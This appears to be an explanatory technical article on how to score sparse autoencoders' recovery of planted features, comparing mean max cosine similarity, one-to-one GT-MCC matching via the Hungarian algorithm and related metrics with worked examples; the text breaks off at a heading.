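# Metrics for scoring how well sparse dictionaries recover planted features

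## Planted features and why scoring them needs a rule

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and a single number in that list rarely has a clear meaning. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature, meaning one thing the model represents, such as a language or a profession.

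Checking whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found a language model's true features is hard, because nobody has a list of them. So researchers also test SAEs on artificial data whose features they know. They pick some directions, build activation vectors out of them, train an SAE on those vectors, and look for the original directions among the learned ones. The directions they picked are called planted features, or sometimes true or ground-truth features.

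Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an early version of this test in 2022. They were unsure what to expect, because an SAE might have reconstructed the data well using directions that had little to do with the planted ones. On their toy data, it recovered the planted directions almost completely over a fairly wide range of settings. Later experiments on harder data have often had much worse results, and how much worse depends partly on how the experimenter scores recovery.

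### Making the data

The experimenter first chooses N directions in a space of D dimensions, usually at random, and scales each to length one. Call them f₁, f₂ and so on. To make one artificial activation vector x, the experimenter switches each feature on or off at random, with "off" far more likely, draws a random strength aᵢ for every feature that is on, and adds up the results:

x = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ, with aᵢ = 0 for every feature that is off

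Suppose there are four planted features, e₁ to e₄, one along each axis of a four-dimensional space. If only e₁ and e₃ fire, with strengths 2 and 1, then x = (2, 0, 1, 0). The SAE trains on many vectors like this one, without being given the planted directions.

Real experiments are larger. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) plants 256 features in 64 dimensions. In its simplest setting, each feature fires on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) plants 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a public benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

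| Experiment | Planted features (N) | Dimensions (D) | Features per dimension | Active on one input, on average | Latents in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 | about 8 | 256 or 512 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 3,200 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | about 21 | 34 | 4,096 |

The generators also differ in which features fire together. Korznikov and colleagues switch features on independently, and compare a setting where all features are equally common with one where a few are common and most are rare. Plascencia pairs some features as parent and child, so that the child never fires without the parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange most of their features in parent-child trees and add further correlations, because concepts in language are related in these ways, as when every golden retriever is a dog.

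Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a successful recovery holds for the chosen generator, and that extending it to a trained network means checking assumptions about features that nobody has observed. A failure is more likely to carry over to a trained network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that cannot find features that are exactly fixed directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where features may be only roughly fixed directions.

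### The autoencoder and its usual measurements

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes one number for each of its hidden units, which researchers call latents:

zⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here uⱼ is a learned vector, bⱼ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Latent j fires on an input when zⱼ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input from the latents that fired:

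x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ wⱼ

The vector wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, which that latent adds to the reconstruction. Many SAEs also add a constant offset. The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions, and its width is the number of directions. Researchers usually look for an SAE's planted features among the wⱼ.

Training lowers the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. The classic method minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, where the second term, the L1 penalty, penalises total activation with weight λ. Other designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

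Two numbers summarise how well this went. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input. The planted data has an L0 of its own, and Korznikov and colleagues, whose data has 20 features active on average, set their SAEs to the same 20. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average input:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

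where E is the average over inputs. An SAE that returned the average activation every time would get 0, and perfect reconstruction gets 1. A value of 0.71 means that 29 per cent of the variance is missing from the reconstruction.

Neither formula contains a planted direction, so researchers can compute both on a real language model, which is why they rely on them. But both can give good scores when the dictionary is wrong. In 2022, Conjecture found that SAEs trained with too low an L1 penalty reconstructed the toy data well but recovered the planted features poorly. To measure recovery, the experimenter has to compare the learned directions with the planted ones.

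### Comparing two directions

The standard comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Vectors that point the same way have cosine 1, perpendicular vectors have 0, and opposite vectors have −1. When both vectors have length one, the cosine is their dot product. The vector (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) has cosine 0.8 with e₁, an angle of about 37 degrees. High cosines are easy to overrate because even 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees.

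Cosines also describe how tightly the planted features crowd each other. A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, so when N is larger than D some of them must overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they suspect that language models use it to hold more features than they have dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the crowding by taking, for each planted feature, the largest absolute cosine it has with any other planted feature, and averaging:

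ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ≠ᵢ |fᵢ · fₖ|

In their benchmark ρ is about 0.15, so a typical feature's nearest neighbour is about 81 degrees away. That is close to perpendicular, but a latent that reads along one feature's direction still picks up about 15 per cent of the neighbour's strength whenever the neighbour fires.

### Why a position-by-position comparison fails

The training loss of an SAE doesn't depend on how its latents are numbered, so the random starting weights determine their order arbitrarily. Comparing the first learned direction with the first planted one, the second with the second, and so on can therefore give a low score to an SAE that recovered every feature. For example, if an SAE learns four planted directions exactly but in the order e₂, e₃, e₄, e₁, all four of these cosines are zero.

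Order is one of several ambiguities that researchers in dictionary learning, the older field behind SAEs, worked out long ago and that Gribonval and Schnass (2009) cover in *Dictionary Identification*. The first is scale. Doubling wⱼ and halving zⱼ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the L1 penalty, so an unconstrained SAE could keep lengthening its decoder vectors indefinitely. Gribonval and Schnass fix every direction at length one, and both Conjecture and Plascencia impose the same constraint during training. Cosine similarity ignores length, so scale does not affect the score.

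Flipping the signs of both wⱼ and zⱼ leaves their product unchanged, so Gribonval and Schnass require only that a method recover the dictionary "up to permutation and sign change". *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) allows for the same changes when it defines how close two dictionaries are. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) counts p! orderings and 2ᵖ sign patterns for a dictionary of p directions, so even four directions give 24 × 16 = 384 versions of one solution.

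For most SAEs, though, the sign of a latent's direction matters, because ReLU latents never go negative. If the planted strengths are positive as well, a latent with direction −e₁ can only subtract e₁ from the reconstruction, so it is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues and Plascencia accordingly use the signed cosine. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the absolute value, which would give that latent a perfect score even though their planted strengths are never negative either. The absolute value makes more sense for data like that in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where strengths come from a standard normal distribution and are negative half the time. A ReLU latent along +f can then represent only the positive strengths, so a second latent along −f has to represent the negative ones.

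The two sets may also differ in size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features, arguing that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features. At least 12,288 planted features therefore cannot have their own latent. Conjecture instead trained dictionaries up to eight times as large as the planted set, which leaves many latents spare. Some of these never fire, and others may duplicate other latents.

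An experimenter needs a rule for matching the SAE's learned directions to the planted features. The rule has to specify whether one latent may match two features and whether unmatched latents lower the score. Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) matches each planted feature to its closest latent, even if that latent is already matched to another feature, whereas the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC) pairs latents and features one to one. The two metrics can give quite different scores to the same dictionary.

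### Right direction, right moment

Even a perfect rule for matching directions covers only half of a latent. A latent has a decoder side, the direction it adds, and an encoder side, which determines when it fires, and either can be right while the other is wrong. For example, a latent's decoder direction can be exactly e₁ while its offset bⱼ is so negative that it fires only when e₁ is unusually strong, so it misses most of the inputs that contain e₁. Another latent might fire on exactly the inputs that contain e₂ but add a direction halfway between e₂ and something else.

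Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, uses separate scores for how closely the decoder directions match the planted ones and for whether latents fire on the right inputs. The paper's controls show why one score is not enough. In one control, Chanin shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The set of directions is unchanged, so a score that ignores order stays the same, but nearly every latent now adds a direction that belongs to another latent. At the other extreme, an artificial oracle gets 1.0 on both scores by construction, because its decoder holds 4,096 of the planted directions and its encoder returns their exact strengths.

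### A four-feature example

A dictionary small enough to check by hand makes the differences between scores easier to see. The planted features are e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄, perpendicular to one another in four dimensions, so there is no superposition to complicate matters. An SAE of width four has ended up with these decoder directions, all of length one:

- w₁ = e₁
- w₂ = 0.8 e₁ + 0.6 e₂
- w₃ = (e₃ + e₄)/√2
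- w₄ = 0.96 e₁ + 0.28 e₃

Each entry below is the cosine between a learned direction and a planted one. Each row compares one latent with every planted feature, and each column compares one planted feature with every latent in the dictionary.

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| w₂ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| w₃ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| w₄ | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

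No entry is negative, so signed and absolute cosines agree here. Only w₁ is the result the experimenter wanted. The latent w₄ nearly duplicates it, 16 degrees from e₁ and tilted slightly towards e₃. The latent w₂ is mostly e₁ with a good deal of e₂, and it is the only latent with any e₂ component. The latent w₃ merges e₃ and e₄, at 45 degrees to each. Three of the four latents have e₁ as their largest component, and none points at e₂, e₃ or e₄ alone.

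Training can favor this merger. When e₃ and e₄ both fire with strength 1, a correct dictionary needs two latents to reconstruct the input, with a total activity of 2. The merged latent reconstructs it exactly on its own with an activity of 1.41, so both L0 and the L1 penalty are lower. When e₃ fires without e₄, the best reconstruction from w₃ alone is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which loses half of the input's squared length. If the two features nearly always fire together, this error is rare and adds little to the average loss.

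Plascencia defines these defects formally. A planted feature is split when at least two latents that fire have cosine 0.95 or more with it, as w₁ and w₄ do with e₁. A latent merges two features when it lies within 0.05 of some weighted sum of them, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine with each is at most 0.9. Both w₃ and the lopsided w₂ meet this definition. In the simplest case, where there are two features and one never fires without the other, theory predicts that the best solution to the training objective merges them. Yet none of the 200 SAEs in Plascencia's main runs contained a merger by this definition, so the example illustrates possible faults without indicating how often each one occurs.

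## Mean max cosine similarity

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average cosine between each planted feature and its closest latent. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used it in December 2022 to score the toy experiments they ran at Conjecture. For N planted directions fᵢ and M decoder directions wⱼ:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, wⱼ)

To compute mean max cosine similarity, the experimenter takes the cosine between every planted feature and every latent, as in the table for the four-feature example. The experimenter then finds the largest cosine for each planted feature and averages these N maxima. The order of the latents doesn't affect the score, and neither does a latent that is no feature's best match.

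A score of 1 means that every planted feature has an exact copy in the dictionary. Lower scores are harder to interpret because very different dictionaries can have the same score.

### Averaging over features or over latents

In the four-feature example, the best match for e₁ is w₁, with cosine 1, and the best match for e₂ is w₂, with cosine 0.6. The merged latent w₃ is the best match for both e₃ and e₄, with cosine 0.707 each time. Averaging over planted features gives:

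(1 + 0.6 + 0.707 + 0.707) / 4 = 0.754

The same table gives a different score if the experimenter averages over latents, taking the largest cosine in each row:

(1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(fᵢ, wⱼ) = (1 + 0.8 + 0.707 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.867

A paper could report either number as the MMCS between the dictionary and the planted features. The 0.754 measures how much of the planted set the SAE found, while the 0.867 measures how much of the dictionary lies close to some planted feature. The second number is higher because three of the four latents are close to e₁, so their maximum similarities are large whether or not any latent covers e₂.

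The gap between the two averages can be much wider. An SAE with four copies of e₁ scores 1 if the average is over latents and 0.25 if it is over planted features. An SAE that has all four planted directions and a thousand random ones scores 1 over planted features and less than 1 over latents.

Whether it is better to average over planted features or over latents depends partly on the SAE's width. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, planted features outnumber latents four to one. If an SAE copied a quarter of the features perfectly, the remaining features would have an average maximum cosine similarity of about 0.15 or less with its latents. The SAE would score at most about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.36 over planted features, but 1 over latents. Conjecture averaged over planted features, and its main experiments gave the SAE at least one latent per planted feature.

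### Signs and dead latents

The score also depends on whether the cosines are signed or absolute, and papers often don't discuss this choice. Conjecture's description uses signed cosines, as do Korznikov and colleagues, who took their recovery measure from it.

Suppose training had left w₁ at −e₁ instead of e₁ in the example. With absolute cosines, both averages stay the same. With signed cosines, the best match for e₁ becomes w₄, at 0.96, so the average over planted features falls only from 0.754 to 0.744. The average over latents falls from 0.867 to 0.617, because w₁ no longer has a positive cosine with any planted feature. A near-duplicate latent can therefore mask a sign error in the average over planted features. Absolute cosines also raise chance scores, because each feature can then match the opposite of any latent, which doubles the number of directions that might match by luck.

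The other choice is whether to include dead latents, which never fire but still have a decoder direction. Including them can raise the average over planted features but never lower it. If w₁ were dead in the original example, a score over all latents would still count e₁ as recovered, even though w₁ would never contribute to a reconstruction. The score over live latents only would be 0.744.

Conjecture counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 500 training batches, but took the maximum over the whole dictionary, including dead latents. They argued that a latent is unlikely to have matched a feature exactly before it died, so a live latent will normally have a higher cosine similarity with that feature. This is reasonable when the SAE has found nearly all the features. When it has missed many, a dead latent may well be the closest direction to one of them by accident. Lee, Kwon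 and colleagues (2026) drop dead latents before comparing the directions learned by two SAEs in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, a study of models that place images and text in one shared space.

### What can hide behind a good score

The average over planted features does not penalize extra latents. Deleting the near-duplicate w₄ from the example leaves the score at 0.754. Averaging over latents is worse in this respect because the redundant latent raises the score, which drops from 0.867 to 0.836 without it. In a 2022 report, Conjecture acknowledged that MMCS fails to account for redundant copies and suggested looking for a better metric.

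One remedy is to score duplication separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the best-matching planted feature for each latent, then compute feature uniqueness, the fraction of latents that track distinct features. In the example, w₁, w₂ and w₄ all match e₁ best, and w₃ matches e₃ and e₄ equally well. With either choice for w₃, the four latents match two distinct features, so feature uniqueness is 0.5.

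Mergers cause a stranger problem. Since w₃ is the best match for both e₃ and e₄, it adds 0.707 to the sum twice, or 1.414 in total. Now replace it with an exact copy of e₃. That latent adds 1 for e₃ and nothing for e₄, and the average over planted features falls:

(1 + 0.6 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.65

The SAE now finds two planted features exactly instead of one, but its MMCS has dropped from 0.754 to 0.65. The effect grows with the number of features merged. A latent that blends m perpendicular features equally has cosine 1/√m with each, so it contributes √m to the sum, while an exact copy of one feature contributes 1.

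A latent that merges two planted features scores even higher when the features overlap. If two features have cosine ρ with each other, the direction halfway between them has cosine √((1 + ρ)/2) with each, which is 0.707 for perpendicular features and 0.866 for ρ = 0.5. Lee and colleagues measure merging directly with a feature collapse rate. In their artificial data, a concept may have one direction for images and a slightly different one for text, and the rate is the share of concepts for which both directions have the same latent as their best match. A single SAE trained on images and text together tended to merge the two directions when they were close but not identical. Separate SAEs for images and text avoided this.

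The mean also does not show how the cosines are spread. If the planted features are e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄, a dictionary whose only latent is (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2 has a cosine of 0.5 with each feature, so it scores 0.5. A dictionary containing only e₁ and e₂ also scores 0.5, because its best cosines are 1 for two features and 0 for the other two. Readers of Conjecture's report asked for a histogram of the best cosines for this reason, especially where the mean was middling.

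A high mean can also hide weaker matches. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs of two widths trained on the same network, without planted features. In layer 1, the best cosines average 0.94, and more than 80 per cent of the smaller dictionary's latents have a match above 0.9 in the larger one. In the deeper layers, the mean is still about 0.90, but only 55 to 65 per cent of latents have a match above 0.9. If 60 per cent of latents averaged 0.97, the other 40 per cent would have to average about 0.80, roughly the cosine between w₂ and e₁ in the running example.

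Korznikov and colleagues plot the best cosine for each planted feature against how often the feature fires. MMCS gives every planted feature the same weight, whereas the training loss depends on how often and how strongly each one fires. In their setting with unequal frequencies, the firing probabilities range from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to about 1 in 16, so a latent for one of the rarest features would hardly reduce the loss. An SAE with a limited number of latents may therefore ignore most of the planted features without much harm to its reconstruction. The plot shows this pattern, with the SAEs recovering the frequent features and almost none of the rarer ones. A low average alone could not distinguish this from a uniformly poor match.

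### The 2022 toy experiment

Conjecture planted 512 features in 256 dimensions, drawing each direction at random from the unit sphere. About five features fired on each input, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some features fired more often than others, and their firing was correlated. To set the firing probabilities, the researchers drew 512 numbers from a normal distribution with random correlations and converted each to a value between 0 and 1. They then made the values decay exponentially along the list, so that later features fired less often, and rescaled them to keep an average of five active features. Finally, they used these probabilities to sample which features were on.

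The first SAE had 512 latents, one for each planted feature, and the training loss was:

(1/256) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/M) Σⱼ zⱼ

MMCS was high when the strength of the L1 penalty, α, was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, a range Conjecture called a "Goldilocks zone". Too many latents fired when the penalty was weaker, and too few when it was stronger.

The researchers then fixed α at 0.1 and made the dictionary wider. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the planted set, although MMCS declined slowly as they grew. They found this encouraging because nobody knows how many features a real network has, and if an SAE tolerates spare latents, experimenters don't have to guess the number exactly. However, MMCS could not have revealed any harm from the spare latents. The result shows that the larger dictionaries contained good copies of the planted features, but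 it provides little information about what the other latents had learned.

Adding latents to a fixed dictionary can never lower MMCS, so the slow decline means that the larger SAEs learned slightly worse copies of the features. Conjecture found that larger dictionaries needed larger values of α, and Sharkey later described a likely cause, the mistake of dividing the penalty by M. With the same α, the penalty on each unit of activation at 4,096 latents is an eighth of what it is at 512. An α of 0.1 is then equivalent to 0.0125 in the original SAE, which is below the range that worked best there.

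Conjecture also trained denoising autoencoders on equally common, uncorrelated features. These too recovered the planted directions, though usually with a slightly lower MMCS, and the range of suitable noise levels was narrower than the range of suitable L1 penalties.

The basic result has held up in replications. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeats the toy experiments with public code, which the original lacked, and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. However, a replication on the same kind of data can't show whether the result extends to harder data. Conjecture itself listed the limited superposition, with only two features per dimension, as a possible weakness.

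### Recovery on harder data

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a ratio of about two makes recovery too easy, so they use 32. Their results depend heavily on the type of SAE. When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. With a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch rather than for each input, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a best cosine above 0.8. When the frequencies were unequal, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the three other designs between 7 and 9 per cent.

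In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) gradually increased the number of planted features while keeping the dimension at 768 and the average number of active features at 60. They trained on a million artificial activations for five epochs. The table gives the mean cosine between planted features and learned directions when all features are equally common.

| Planted features | Features per dimension | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
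|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Choi and colleagues computed these figures after matching latents to features one to one, so the figures are not MMCS values. The MMCS of the same dictionaries would be at least as high, because a feature's closest latent is at least as similar to it as the latent assigned by one-to-one matching. The matching rule makes little difference to the main finding in the easy cases, where a mean of 0.98 leaves almost no room for a higher score. The scores could differ more in the hard cases.

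Recovery is nearly perfect at four features per dimension and poor at sixteen, with the same training procedure. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why some earlier synthetic studies reported success and others failure. They also found that recovery fell as feature frequencies became more unequal. Conjecture's success and the failures Korznikov and colleagues report come from different data, so the results are compatible.

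The number of features per dimension can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) also planted 32 features per dimension (4,096 features in 128 dimensions) and trained SAEs with four times as many latents as features. They recovered nearly all the features with both TopK and their own method, which adjusts each latent's offset to control how often it fires. Each of their inputs contained only 3 active features, compared with 20 in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, and features are easier to separate when fewer are active. Chen and colleagues also used more latents per feature, so their result does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

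The best design also varies between settings. TopK was the best of the four SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, but in the table it did worse than the plain ReLU SAE at every size above 3,072 features. An MMCS from one toy setting is weak evidence about which design will recover more features in another.

The data contained enough information to recover the planted directions, though the ordinary SAEs failed to do so. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse set of strengths for each input separately, and added a penalty on similar directions that fire together. This method recovered the planted directions almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings.

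### Scores based on distance and reconstruction

Researchers at Anthropic, who were testing similar autoencoders in 2022, measured recovery by the length of the difference between vectors instead of the cosine. A simple version of such a score is:

(1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖fᵢ − wⱼ‖

The distance is 0 for a perfect match, so lower is better. When both vectors have length one, ‖f − w‖² = 2 − 2 cos(f, w), so the distance and the cosine always pick the same best latent. In the running example, the distances are 0 for e₁, 0.894 for e₂, and 0.765 for each of e₃ and e₄, and the mean over all four is 0.606.

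Cosine similarity and distance give different scores when vector lengths vary. A decoder direction of 2e₁ has cosine 1 with e₁ but is at distance 1 from it. Sensitivity to length is useful if the planted features have different lengths and the experimenter wants the SAE to recover those lengths too. It is a problem if training leaves the decoder lengths unconstrained, because the distance then depends on an arbitrary scale. The Anthropic researchers also noted that their measure lacked the readable 0-to-1 scale they liked in MMCS.

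Lee and colleagues use a score that involves no matching. They feed each planted direction into the SAE as if it were an activation vector, and measure how badly the SAE reconstructs it:

feature recovery error = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ − f̂ᵢ‖²

where f̂ᵢ is the SAE's output for the input fᵢ. In their experiments they average this over the image and text directions of 1,024 shared concepts.

The connection to MMCS is clearest in a simplified SAE where only the strongest latent fires, its encoder and decoder directions are the same, and it has no offset. For a planted feature whose best cosine is c, this SAE outputs the best latent's direction scaled by c, which leaves an error of 1 − c². The score therefore uses the same best cosines as MMCS, but squares them. In the running example, the errors are 0, 0.64, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.41.

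When several latents fire, feature recovery error can be 0 even if no single latent matches the planted feature. Suppose the planted feature is (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and the SAE has latents for e₁ and e₂ but none for the combination. Both latents fire at 0.707 and their sum reconstructs the feature exactly, so the feature recovery error is 0, but the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any latent is only 0.707.

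Feeding in one feature at a time also tests the encoder on unusual inputs. In the data of Lee and colleagues, about 15 features are active on an average image input, so the SAE almost never receives a lone planted direction during training. Its latents may respond differently when 14 other features are also active, and the recovery error does not measure that interference.

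## One-to-one matching of latents to planted features

Under MMCS, one latent can be the best match for several planted features, which is how the merged latent w₃ in the four-feature example earned 0.707 twice. The ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC) closes that loophole by pairing features and latents off, so that no latent counts for more than one feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as follows, for N planted features fᵢ and M decoder directions wⱼ:

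GT-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(fᵢ, wⱼ)|, with n = min(N, M)

The sum runs over the n pairs in one complete pairing, and the maximum is taken over all such pairings. The name comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating a mixed recording into its sources. The Matthews correlation coefficient is an unrelated metric that is also abbreviated MCC.

Four features and four latents allow 24 pairings. The best one is e₁–w₁, e₂–w₂, e₃–w₄ and e₄–w₃:

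(1 + 0.6 + 0.28 + 0.707) / 4 = 0.647

The MMCS of this dictionary was 0.754, and the one-to-one score differs only because of e₃. One-to-one matching can assign the merged latent to only one of e₃ and e₄, so e₃ is matched to w₄, with a cosine similarity of 0.28.

GT-MCC also avoids a flaw of MMCS, which can fall when a merger is split. Replacing w₃ with an exact copy of e₃ lowers MMCS from 0.754 to 0.65 but raises GT-MCC from 0.647 to 0.65. The gain is small because e₄ is then matched to w₄, which has no e₄ component.

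The best pairing can match a latent to a feature it does not represent. The latent w₄ lies 16 degrees from e₁ and 74 degrees from e₃, and it is paired with e₃ only because e₁ is paired with w₁. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the one-to-one pairing for GT-MCC, but they score a latent's firing against its closest feature. Their benchmark would therefore compare w₄ with e₃ for GT-MCC and with e₁ for the firing score.

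### Finding the best pairing

The assignment problem is to choose one entry from each row and each column of a table so that the total is as large as possible. Trying every pairing soon becomes impractical, since 16 features and 16 latents can be paired in about 21 trillion ways. Song and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, published by Harold Kuhn in 1955, which finds the best pairing without listing the others.

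The algorithm minimizes a total, so each cosine c becomes a distance, 1 − c. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row, so subtracting the same number from a whole row lowers every pairing's total by that number and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same is true of columns. The algorithm keeps shifting rows and columns in this way, without letting any entry go below zero, until it can build a complete pairing out of zeros. No pairing can have a total below zero, so that one must be the best.

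In the running example, the smallest costs in the rows for w₁ to w₄ are 0, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.04. After subtracting each from its row, every column contains a zero except e₂, whose smallest entry is 0.20. Subtracting that from the column gives:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| w₃ | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

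These zeros do not yet contain a complete pairing, because w₁ and w₄ both have their only zero under e₁. The algorithm detects this by covering all the zeros with as few lines as possible. Three lines are enough here (column e₁ and rows w₂ and w₃), and a complete pairing exists only when four are needed.

The smallest uncovered entry is 0.68, where w₄ meets e₃. The algorithm subtracts 0.68 from the two uncovered rows, w₁ and w₄, and adds it back to the covered column, e₁, so that the zeros there survive:

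| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| w₂ | 0.68 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| w₃ | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| w₄ | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.28 |

Now w₄ has a zero under e₃. Pairing w₄ with e₃ allows a complete pairing, with w₃ matched to e₄, w₁ to e₁ and w₂ to e₂. The original costs of these pairs add up to 1.41, so their cosines add up to 4 − 1.41 = 2.59, and the mean cosine is 0.647. On a larger table, the algorithm repeats the covering and shifting until a complete pairing appears. If the numbers of latents and features differ, the experimenter can fill out the table with dummy rows or columns of cosine zero.

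A greedy method is simpler. *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment* (Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif) describes an algorithm that takes the largest cosine in the table, records that pair, deletes its row and column, and repeats. In the running example, it starts with e₁–w₁ and then reaches a tie, because w₃ has the same cosine with e₃ and e₄. Matching w₃ to e₄ leads to the best pairing, with a score of 0.647. Matching w₃ to e₃ instead pairs w₄ with e₄ at cosine zero, and the score drops to 0.577. The arbitrary order of the columns determines which match the algorithm makes.

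Greedy matching can go wrong even without ties. Chevallier and colleagues give a toy case with three planted directions and three learned ones, in which a pair counts as a find if its cosine exceeds 0.99. The first planted direction has cosine 0.998 with the first learned one and 0.996 with the second. The second planted direction exceeds 0.99 only with the first learned one, at 0.997. Greedy matching pairs the two first directions, which leaves the second planted direction with no match above 0.99, so it reports two finds out of three. The best pairing matches the first planted direction to the second learned one and the second planted direction to the first learned one, and finds all three.

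This failure requires unusual data, because two planted directions that both lie so close to one learned direction can be at most about 8 degrees apart. When planted features are nearly perpendicular, a latent cannot be close to two of them, so greedy and optimal matching will differ mostly on poor matches. The greedy total is also always at least half the best total, because each greedy choice blocks at most two pairs of the best pairing, and neither has a larger cosine than the chosen pair.

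The exact method, the Hungarian algorithm, is slower. Its running time grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two learned dictionaries of 65,536 latents each, whose table of cosines has 4.3 billion entries. They call this use of the same formula PW-MCC. For toy data the running time hardly matters. The Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning* documents a library that includes scores based on Hungarian matching.

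### Dividing by the smaller set

The n in the formula is the size of the smaller set, so when there are fewer latents than planted features, the average leaves out the unmatched features.

| Latents kept | GT-MCC | Same total divided by all 4 features |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 0.769 | 0.577 |
| w₁, w₃ | 0.854 | 0.427 |
| w₁ | 1.000 | 0.250 |

GT-MCC rises with every deletion, and a dictionary with one correct latent gets a perfect score even though it misses three of the four features. When features greatly outnumber latents, the latents seldom compete for the same feature, so GT-MCC is close to the version of MMCS that averages over latents. It then measures how clean the latents are but hardly measures how much of the planted set they cover.

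Song and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 80 latents and 800 planted features and got a GT-MCC of 0.75. That score averages the cosines of only the 80 matched pairs. Counting the 720 unmatched features as zero lowers the average to 0.075. Some of the 0.75 is also due to chance, because each latent has many chances to lie close to one of 800 directions.

The setup that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, with 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, has the same property on a larger scale. They defend using fewer latents than features because a narrow SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent, and they want to know which designs resist this. The smaller denominator suits that question because an SAE scores 1 if each of its latents exactly copies some feature.

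This choice can mislead comparisons between SAEs of different widths. A wider SAE may add thousands of latents that are decent but imperfect copies of features the narrower one lacked, so GT-MCC can fall even though the SAE has found more of the planted features. Dividing the matched total by N as well takes no extra computation, and the two scores together distinguish how cleanly the latents match from how much of the planted set they cover.

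When latents outnumber features, the score instead leaves out the spare latents, whatever their directions, because each planted feature is matched to only one latent. GT-MCC therefore penalizes duplicates no more than MMCS does. With 160 latents for 80 features, Song and colleagues measured a GT-MCC of 0.95 even though the dictionary held many near-copies.

### Uniqueness

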